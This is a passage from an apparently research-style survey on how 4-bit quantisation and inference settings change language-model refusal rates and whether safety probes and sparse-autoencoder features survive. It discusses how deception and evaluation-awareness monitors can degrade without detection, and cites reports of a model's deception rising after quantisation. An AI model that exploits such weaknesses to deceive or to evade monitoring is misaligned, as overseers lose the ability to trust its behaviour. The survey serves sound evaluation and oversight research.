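Several groups try to prevent or undo the loss of safety, some by changing the quantiser. The objective that GPTQ usually minimises does not distinguish errors that affect refusal from errors that don't. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) identifies and protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of alignment to the quantiser's objective.

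Other methods repair the model after rounding. *Q-resafe* patches the quantised model to restore its safety, and Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* projects the quantised weights back into subspaces associated with safe behaviour.

Kaya's results suggest two checks on such claims. The first is to compare the repair, which changes the weights again, with random weight changes of equal size. In Llama-3.2-3B, a random change as large as the rounding error could move compliance by 6 or 7 points in either direction, so a gain of that size after repair is convincing only if the random changes don't also produce it. The second is to test the repaired model on harmless requests. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B already refused too many of those, and a method that only raises the refusal rate would take it further from the original.

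## Reading probes and interpretability features on a quantised model

Researchers usually fit a probe on a 16-bit model, and someone who can only run a 4-bit copy may want to use the same probe. The refusal tests in the previous section compared the two models' replies. A probe uses an activation from partway through the model, so whether the replies change is not a reliable guide to whether the probe still works. The limited evidence suggests that probes still rank prompts well after quantisation. Their thresholds are less reliable, and individual sparse-autoencoder features can be fragile.

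### How quantisation changes a probe score

For a given prompt, let h be the activation in the 16-bit model and h + e the activation in the quantised model. A probe with weights v and bias b then gives the quantised model the score

v · (h + e) + b = (v · h + b) + v · e

Quantisation changes a linear probe's score by v · e, where v is the probe's direction and e is the error in the activation. Errors perpendicular to v therefore have no effect on the score, however large they are. When only the weights are quantised, e is the accumulated effect of the rounded weights in all earlier layers.

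Suppose the probe has to separate positive prompts, such as harmful requests, from negative ones. The average of v · e over all prompts shifts every score by the same amount. If the average differs between the two classes, that difference can move their scores closer together, so the probe's direction separates them less well. The rest of v · e varies from prompt to prompt and adds spread to the scores.

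Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive prompt scores higher than a random negative one. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives. In the example below, the full-precision classes have means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags every score above 1.

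| Scores | Class means | Standard deviation | AUROC | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Offset of −0.8 | −0.8 and 1.2 | 1 | 0.92 | 58% | 4% |
| Independent noise added | 0 and 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 76% | 24% |
| Classes closer together | 0 and 1.4 | 1 | 0.84 | 66% | 16% |

The offset cuts detection from 84% to 58%, but it shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.2 restores the original performance exactly. Added noise (here with a standard deviation of 1) makes the classes overlap more, and no threshold can undo that. A threshold of 0.59 would bring detection back to 84%, but the probe would then flag 34% of the negative prompts instead of 16%. Changing the threshold also cannot undo the extra overlap when the classes move closer together.

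We should expect some offset in weight-only builds. If a layer's weight error is E and its average input is x̄, its output changes by Ex̄ on average. The average input is rarely zero, and a few channels carry large activations on nearly every prompt, so part of the error is much the same across prompts. The shift that Kaya measured along Qwen2.5-3B's refusal direction is an offset of this kind.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated both kinds of failure. A pure offset left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large offset, but only 17–37% of the loss when the signal weakened relative to the noise. The simulation does not show how often real quantisation causes either failure.

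Varshney recommends regressing the quantised scores on the full-precision scores for the same prompts to find out which one has occurred. The offset of −0.8 in the example would give a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.8, and the added noise would appear as scatter around the line. Neither check needs labels. If the slope is below 1, labelled prompts are needed to tell whether the classes have moved closer together or all scores have shrunk in proportion, which would not change their ranking.

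### Tests of probes on changed models

No published study appears to train a probe for deception, harmful requests or evaluation awareness on a 16-bit model and then apply it to the 4-bit version, although one could easily exist in such a fast-growing literature. The closest is probably Duan's *Do activation monitors survive model updates?* (2026), which Varshney summarises. Across 840 test conditions with quantisation, the median change in AUROC was between −0.0021 and −0.0062, and fine-tuning damaged the probes much more. Varshney's summary gives neither the bit widths nor the properties that the probes detected. The result suggests that quantisation largely preserves how probes rank examples, but the median could be this small even if a minority of probes were badly damaged, and AUROC stays the same when all of a probe's scores shift by the same amount.

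Tsatsos tested a different change to the model. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a prompt set whose safe and unsafe requests share alarming words.

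The thresholds carried over less well. On the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% of a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged 38–68%. AUROC on this set changed by at most 0.042, so the scores had probably shifted relative to the threshold. If fine-tuning can shift scores this way while leaving the ranking almost intact, quantisation might too.

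Tsatsos loaded all three of his 32-billion-parameter models in NF4. The probe fitted on the base model had an AUROC of 0.931 on XSTest, the highest of the four families, so fitting a probe directly on a 4-bit model can work well. He did not run these models at 16 bits, so the effect of rounding is unknown.

Deception probes have an additional problem, because quantisation may change the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a significant rise in one model's deception rate at INT4, although the model still followed instructions coherently. The paper measured only behaviour and used no probes. Labels based on the 16-bit model's replies may not be valid for the 4-bit build, although labels that describe the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, remain valid. In Kaya's test with supplied openings, 18% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies changed label at 4 bits. A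 probe that predicted every 4-bit reply correctly would then score only 82% against the 16-bit labels, because the other 18% of those labels would be wrong for the 4-bit replies.

### Does the refusal direction move?

The refusal direction is usually the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed it at every layer and several token positions, then selected the version that controlled refusal best. They did this for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models before and after compression.

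In all four quantised builds, the best refusal direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. In four of the five builds made by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, it came from a different layer or token position. Removing the direction made the compressed models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so it still controlled refusal. However, both quantisers used 8 bits, where refusal rates also barely change, so the result provides little evidence about 4-bit builds.

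Varshney quotes a cosine similarity of 0.996 from this study between the refusal directions of the full-precision and quantised models. He objects that such a number means little without its noise floor, the similarity that two estimates of the same direction would have by chance. If a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

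Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the number of coordinates in the activation, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of one coordinate within a class. With 256 prompts per class, Varshney measured floors of 0.978 to 0.994 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on the layer. Two estimates on the same unquantised model can therefore be less similar than the published 0.996.

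Varshney says the number of prompts behind the 0.996 cosine is unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili state that they used 128 training prompts per class to find their directions. If the cosine comes from those prompts, the formula gives a floor of about 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how one extrapolates ρ from Varshney's model to the wider Llama-2-7B. The published figure would be above both, which would make it better evidence of stability than Varshney allows, though only at 8 bits.

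Varshney's own test on Qwen2.5-1.5B used 89 prompts per class and included 4-bit weights. The cosine between the original and quantised directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions estimated from two random halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across splits. The 4-bit direction differed from the original by clearly more than these half-sample estimates differed from each other, so rounding had changed the direction.

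A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15°, and part of that is sampling noise. If the classes are round clouds in activation space and the direction separating them turns by an angle θ, an unchanged probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. In the worked example, a 15° turn would reduce the distance between the classes from 2 to 1.93 and AUROC from 0.921 to 0.914. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88–98% of the separation after turns of 30° to 35°, more than this formula predicts. A detectable rotation can therefore have little effect on a probe. But Varshney's measurement comes from a single small model with simulated rounding, and the turn could be larger elsewhere.

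### Sparse-autoencoder features

A probe looks for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations, and the researcher then tries to work out what each feature represents. In the form that Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe, it computes

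z = σ(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bz + c

The list z holds the feature values and is much longer than h. The function σ sets low values to zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training adjusts A, B, a and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The second term penalises active features, so only a few are non-zero for any token. Each row of A works like a probe with a built-in threshold, so a feature is subject to the same offsets and noise as a probe score. An offset can stop a weak feature from activating, or make it activate where it previously did not.

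Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features keep their activation patterns. He took a published SAE for each of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and left it unchanged while he rounded the model's weights to between 8 and 4 bits. For each feature, he computed the correlation between its values in the original and quantised models over the same tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. He classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, damaged if it was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between. He excluded features that were active on less than 0.1% of tokens.

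| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0.0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0.0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% |

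At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded, so someone who checked only perplexity would have thought the quantised model at least as good as the original. At 4 bits, the width most people use, perplexity worsens enough to make the damage clear. Duan's title therefore applies to 6 and 7 bits rather than to 4.

The improvement at 7 bits may also be peculiar to his set-up. Gemma's perplexity was 458.5 before any rounding, and 46.4 when he gave the model longer context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model at 16 bits, although not necessarily on comparable text. When a model predicts text this badly at full precision, small rounding errors might improve its predictions, even though they would harm them under normal conditions.

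Duan's rounding was also harsher than common 4-bit methods. He used one scale per output channel, which covers thousands of weights, while NF4 uses one for every 64 weights. His average error was about 21% of the average weight at 4 bits and 10% at 5 bits. Varshney's 4-bit build, which used small groups, had a relative error of about 11%. The two models differ, and the exact error measures may too, but a typical 4-bit build is probably closer to Duan's 5-bit results than to his 4-bit results. Even at 5 bits, only 28% of Gemma's features survived.

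Feature survival also varied between layers. At 5 bits, 38.0% of features survived at layer 4 of Pythia, the layer used in the table, compared with 94.7% at layer 2. This difference is too large for either figure to be a safe guide to another layer or model, although Duan takes the layer 2 result as confirmation that his finding is general. Errors that build up from layer to layer, differences between the two autoencoders, or both may explain the gap.

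In the worked example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the correlation between old and new scores to about 0.82, assuming equal numbers of prompts in each class. Duan would call the detector's score degraded, although it still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.84. The correlation cut-off is a convention, and the choice affects how many features count as surviving. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival is 80% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95.

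Quantisation damaged weak features most. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activation and found that at 6 bits, 5% of the lowest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the highest quarter. Pruning damaged largely the same features, so they may be vulnerable to any disturbance of the weights, not just rounding.

Gupte and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about reusing an autoencoder, but only for pruned models. They removed half of the weights from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and compared each model's original autoencoder with a new one trained on the pruned model. The original performed about as well on measures such as how accurately it rebuilt the activations. Both this finding and Duan's can hold, because an autoencoder can rebuild an activation well from a somewhat different mix of features. Duan's test is more relevant to someone who has labelled one feature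 "deception" and wants to monitor it.

The confidence scores that Singh and Sajjad report for NF4 models also look mostly stable. The models were usually slightly less confident at 4 bits, and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse for some combinations of model and task and better for others. But when Llama-2-7B classified toxic comments, its accuracy fell by 14% and its confidence by 13%. The drop in Mistral-7B's strongly contributing neurons, mentioned earlier, came almost entirely from the first block, where the number fell from 513 to 142. Averages over models and tasks can therefore hide a change in the component a safety researcher is studying. None of these measures tests whether a probe direction still works.

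### Why behaviour can change when the direction does not

A preserved direction is compatible with a large change in behaviour, because a difference between class averages cancels any error that the classes share. If the average error is e₊ on harmful prompts and e₋ on harmless ones, the new direction is

(h₊ + e₊) − (h₋ + e₋) = (h₊ − h₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the original averages. When e₊ and e₋ are equal, the direction stays exactly the same, even if every prompt has moved a long way along it. The offset in the worked example does just this. If a model refused whenever its activation passed a certain point along the direction, an offset could remove many refusals without changing the cosine at all. This might be what happened in the builds that Kadadekar found to have lost most of their refusals while the cosine stayed above 0.97.

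An offset along the refusal direction also does not show that a build refuses less, since Kaya found builds that had moved along that direction but did not refuse less. The probe reads one layer, while later layers add their own rounding errors and respond to parts of the activation that the probe ignores. An average over all prompts can also miss changes in behaviour, because most changed replies come from borderline prompts, which have little influence on the average.

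More generally, a property can be readable from a model's activations without predicting what the model does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as an evaluation or as real use. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

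Remarks about being tested were rare, with at least 93.9% of replies containing none, so a strong correlation is hard to find. Adding the direction to the activations made some models talk about being tested. The effect was largest in Qwen3-8B, whose average score rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore had a causal effect even though its normal value predicted these remarks poorly. Heidari and colleagues did not compare precisions, so their study supports the general point but not any claim about 4-bit models.

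It is also unknown whether a direction found at 16 bits can still steer a 4-bit model. Varshney generated 45,000 replies to test this but did not report the refusal rates, because he had labelled refusals by phrase matching and had not checked the labels against human judgement.

### Reusing or refitting the probe

Someone who has trained a probe on a 16-bit model can use it unchanged on the 4-bit version, choose a new threshold for it, or fit a new probe to the 4-bit model's activations.

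| Option | What it requires from the 4-bit build | What it can correct | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse probe and threshold | Nothing | Nothing | The original detector works on this build |
| Reuse probe, refit threshold | Scores on suitable prompts | A common offset | The original direction still separates the classes |
| Refit probe and threshold | Activations with labels | An offset, a turned direction and some kinds of noise | A linear probe can still read the property at this layer |

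All three need labelled prompts for the final check, and these should not be the ones used to fit the probe or threshold.

Harmless prompts are enough to set a new threshold for the 4-bit model if the aim is a fixed false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold should flag about 20 of 400 harmless prompts. If the 16-bit model is also available, averaging the difference between the two models' scores on the same prompts estimates the offset without labels. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the offset to within about 0.2. Some probes subtract the average training activation from each input. For these, recomputing that average with the 4-bit model on the same training prompts removes the offset.

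The prompts used to set the threshold should resemble those the probe will be used on, because changing the data can matter more than changing the precision. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in his second set. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) found something similar for maps of which attention heads focus on the first token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, reusing a 16-bit map at 4 bits reduced the overlap by 0.099, while using a map from different text reduced it by 0.212.

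Fitting a new probe can correct for a rotated direction, which changing the threshold cannot do. It can also reduce the effect of noise if the noise is concentrated in a few directions, because the new probe can give those directions less weight. As a guide to the likely gain, probes fitted on each of Tsatsos's eight successor models had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused probe. If a new probe performs well on a 4-bit build and the old one does not, quantisation has moved the information rather than destroyed it. If both perform badly, the layer may have lost the information, or there may be too few labelled prompts to find it. Fitting another probe on the 16-bit model with the same prompts would help to distinguish these two explanations.

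However, a refitted probe may rely on different cues from the original, so its success on the 4-bit model does not validate the 16-bit probe. Testing whether a published probe works on quantised models requires running it unchanged and reporting its AUROC, as well as its detection and false-alarm rates at the original threshold.

Many of these comparisons need the 16-bit model, which is hard to run on limited hardware. But checking a probe takes only one forward pass per prompt and no text generation, so a few hundred prompts may be enough, run on a rented machine or more slowly from system RAM. The same data can be used to check SAE features. Training a new autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but a study that depends on five features can compare just those five between the 16-bit and 4-bit models, as long as the prompts activate them often enough.

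## Why local and cloud runs of one model give different scores

A researcher who rents a machine to run the 16-bit model usually changes more than the precision. Often the pilot runs in NF4 or FP16 on a single graphics card, and the reported run uses BF16 or FP8 on a cloud service. If the model refuses 78% of harmful requests in the pilot and 86% in the reported run, quantisation is an obvious suspect, but the two runs may differ in all of these ways:

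| Setting | Local pilot | Cloud run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | NF4 or FP16 | BF16 or FP8 |
| Inference engine | Transformers, llama.cpp or Ollama | vLLM, SGLang or the provider's own |
| Requests per batch | Usually one | Varies with the load |
| GPUs | One | Often several, each with part of the model |
| Stored keys and values (the cache) | 16 bits | Sometimes FP8 |
| Chat template | The researcher's script or the engine | The provider's server |
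| Sampling defaults | The engine's | The provider's |

The kernels, the GPU routines that carry out each operation, also vary with the engine, number format and card. Some differences between local and cloud runs only change rounding errors. Others change the prompt that reaches the model or how the engine chooses tokens, and these cause most of the large score gaps whose cause is known.

### Why the order of addition matters

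Computers round after each floating-point operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. From 256 to 512, neighbouring BF16 values are 2 apart. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

FP16 and FP32 have finer spacing and give 258 in either order.

GPU kernels usually add long sums in FP32 and round only the total to BF16, so they rarely make an error this large within one sum. But the final rounding can magnify a tiny difference between totals, turning 256.9999 and 257.0001 into 256 and 258. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, which the GPU splits into parts and adds separately. The split can change with the kernel, the batch size and the number of GPUs.

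Such a difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two BF16 runs of one prompt that diverge at a single word. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. These figures fit a drop of 0.125 in the logit (raw score) of "know" alone. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have caused the drop.

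Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". From there, the two answers could differ as much as answers to two different prompts. In a refusal test, this risk is greatest in the opening tokens.

FP16's narrower range can cause a more drastic failure. The product 300 × 300 is 90,000, which BF16 stores as 90,112, but FP16's largest finite value is 65,504, so in FP16 the result normally becomes infinity. If this happens to an attention score, the next step subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives "not a number", and the error spreads through the later layers. A model trained in BF16 can therefore break in a pilot on an older card that supports only FP16. Anyone who reads the replies will notice the failure, but automatic labels can hide it. Phrase matching would count an empty or garbled reply as compliance, while a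 judge model that looks for harmful content would count it as safe.

### Batch size and hardware

A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its kernels may split their sums differently depending on the batch size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, it attributes this mainly to the server's changing load, which changes the batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. A local run that handles one prompt at a time avoids this problem, and Kaya's reruns of the same weights gave identical text every time.

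Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in vLLM with greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500 problems.

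| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, which Yuan and colleagues describe as up to 9% variation in accuracy, is a standard deviation. For 12 values, a standard deviation of 9.15 implies a range of at least 17.5 points, so the best and worst configurations must have differed by at least six of the 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model varied by about 1 point.

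The two R1-Distill models write long chains of reasoning, which give a small error more chances to change a token. Their answers could run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the two ordinary chat models. Most refusal tests use short replies, so the chat models' results are probably a better guide to those tests.

Scores still differ between configurations under random sampling, but averaging over many answers reduces the differences. With 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, average accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points across configurations, and with 64 answers at most 0.9. FP32 did not consistently reduce this spread. Much of it is probably ordinary sampling error, because once one token differs, the rest of the answer is in effect a new random draw.

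Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic runs in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. On MATH500, more than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32 and less than 3.4% with LayerCast. Using LayerCast's approach could make a 4-bit build more repeatable, but would not bring it closer to the original model, because the rounded weights stay the same. The conference version of the paper is titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

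Refusal seems to depend much less on batch size. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Changing the batch changed the automatic labels on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as ordinary ones, and the most sensitive model changed on 2.39% of prompts. Of the safety labels that changed, 159 moved towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

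Larsen reports much more instability in *The Instability of Safety*. Even at temperature 0, 5–12% of prompts changed label across five runs, depending on the model. The judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 in Qwen 2.5. Five runs also give a borderline prompt more chances to change than a single comparison. For comparison, Kaya's 4-bit builds changed 8–18% of labels. Batch size alone is therefore unlikely to explain an 8-point gap in refusal between a pilot and a cloud run.

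### The same weights in five engines

The choice of inference engine can matter more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama against a Transformers reference. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Every run used FP16, greedy decoding and one request at a time on an H100.

The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Pape and colleagues then changed the suspected causes one at a time:

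| Engine | Accuracy as first run | Extra start marker removed | Repetition penalty off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47% | – | – |
| vLLM | 78.32% | – | – |
| SGLang | 78.24% | – | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This hurts performance in arithmetic, where a solution has to repeat numbers. Ollama and LMDeploy also insert a start-of-text marker, even when the researcher has already formatted the prompt. In Ollama, the separate gains from correcting the penalty and the marker add up to 19 points, which is more than the whole score gap, so their effects must overlap.

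Once LMDeploy's marker is removed, every engine except Ollama scores between 78.24% and 78.47%. The 16.6-point gap therefore comes mostly from two settings that a user can correct, and none of it comes from a difference in storage format.

Numerical differences had larger effects on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ollama normally reuses stored computations when prompts share a beginning. Turning this off raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions. LMDeploy picked arbitrarily between tokens with identical logits. Making it always pick the token with the lower ID, as PyTorch does, reduced accuracy by the same amount. No numerical setting consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

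The jailbreak success rate against R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted almost all attacks in every engine. Pape and colleagues did not repeat this test with the marker and the penalty corrected, so those two settings may explain some of the variation. The gap is comparable to the shifts Kaya found after 4-bit rounding, so someone who ran a pilot in Ollama and the final test in vLLM could easily mistake it for an effect of quantisation. Kadadekar's audit of quantised models used more than one engine, so engine differences may also have affected its results.

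Readers often can't check for such effects. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to pick out 9,018 that ran open text models. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers that shared no code named the engine. About 63% of 6,098 GitHub repositories from the other papers listed the software their code needs.

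### Differences between hosts

A cloud service adds settings that its customers cannot see. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at a range of hosts, running the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times at each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 83.3% for Amazon, 80.0% for Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI.

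Azure's low score came from a software fault, not from reduced precision. An engineer at Microsoft confirmed that an old version of vLLM had ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used the medium setting. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which Willison thinks helps to explain its result. Amazon's score was unexplained at the time, and five days later it was 80.0%.

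Epoch AI, a research organisation, found similar problems when it tested several open models at different hosts on GPQA. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete answers, or cut answers off below the length they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning setting through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, so all three effort levels gave the same performance. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 less well than the established Qwen3. Splitting a model differently across GPUs had a small but measurable effect.

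Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which lowers benchmark scores. In a safety test, the same failures can make a model look safer, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. Evaluators should count errors and incomplete replies separately from refusals.

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on precision at commercial hosts. It compares the developer's FP8 version of GLM 5.2 with FP4 versions at two other hosts, DeepInfra and Parasail. Each service ran 30 difficult maths problems three times. The developer's service was correct on 88 of 90 attempts, and the FP4 services on 82 and 85. The comparison favours the developer's service because it includes only problems that service had already solved once.

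The FP4 answers were also about 6–7% longer, although the interval for Parasail was consistent with no difference. Five answers on the FP4 services reached the 65,536-token limit, and none did on the FP8 service. Reaching the limit was the main outcome specified in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A statistical test of 140 replies from each service showed that text from both FP4 versions of GLM differed measurably from the FP8 version's. The same test found no difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek trained with 4-bit rounding in mind. DeepInfra served both models in FP4, so a general fault at that host is less likely to explain the GLM result. But the "FP4" label does not identify the quantiser, and a host's settings could still be wrong for one model and right for the other. None of these tests measured refusal.

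### When the prompt is the problem

A formatting bug can make a model look damaged, as happened when one engineer ran Kimi K2 in vLLM. Moonshot AI's test for companies that host its model sends 4,000 requests and counts valid tool calls (structured requests to use a program). Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid calls, but the same model made only 218 in vLLM, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

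The engineer converted the conversations to finished prompts outside vLLM and sent those instead. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to lie in how vLLM applied the chat template, not in the weights or their precision. Three errors came to light:

- vLLM dropped a template option that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it.
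- vLLM converted empty messages to lists, and the template printed the code for the list into the prompt.
- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in an unexpected format, and vLLM's parser threw the whole call away.

After the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, mostly because they named tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting tool names to those in the request. An official service may therefore behave differently from the same weights run on their own. Safety test results may differ for the same reason if a provider filters requests or adds instructions.

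A missing turn marker could also affect refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse in their own turn, and without the marker, a model may continue the user's harmful request instead of responding to it. A pilot with this bug would probably show a low refusal rate at any precision.

Moonshot has since released a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of poor scores came from wrong sampling settings, so the verifier first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then runs five benchmarks covering text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long mathematical answers are meant to expose cache bugs and quantisation losses that short tests can miss. The checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. They don't test refusals, so a host that passes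 could still serve a build that refuses less often.

### Isolating the effect of precision

To isolate the effect of quantisation, an evaluator has to hold everything else fixed, starting with the prompts. The evaluator can apply the chat template once, save the token IDs and check that every engine receives the same sequence. Temperature, top-p, repetition penalty, reasoning effort and maximum length all need explicit values, because engines have different defaults.

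The next step is to run the NF4 build in the cloud engine, on the same rented machine as the BF16 model. Suppose it refuses 84% of requests there:

| Build | Local engine | Cloud engine |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 78% | 84% |
| BF16 | Not run | 86% |

Moving the NF4 build between the local engine and the cloud accounts for 6 of the 8 points, and precision accounts for the other 2. If the higher-precision build can run locally, even slowly and on a subset of prompts, that run would show whether precision has the same effect there. Running each build twice shows how many labels change between identical runs, and a precision effect should be larger than that.

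A 4-bit build also uses different kernels from a BF16 one, so this comparison changes both the weights and the kernels. To separate their effects, the evaluator can unpack the 4-bit weights, save them as a BF16 file and run it with the ordinary BF16 kernels. Any remaining difference from the original model then comes from the rounded weights. Kaya's BF16 copies with the rounding error added were a similar check, and they behaved much like the real 4-bit builds.

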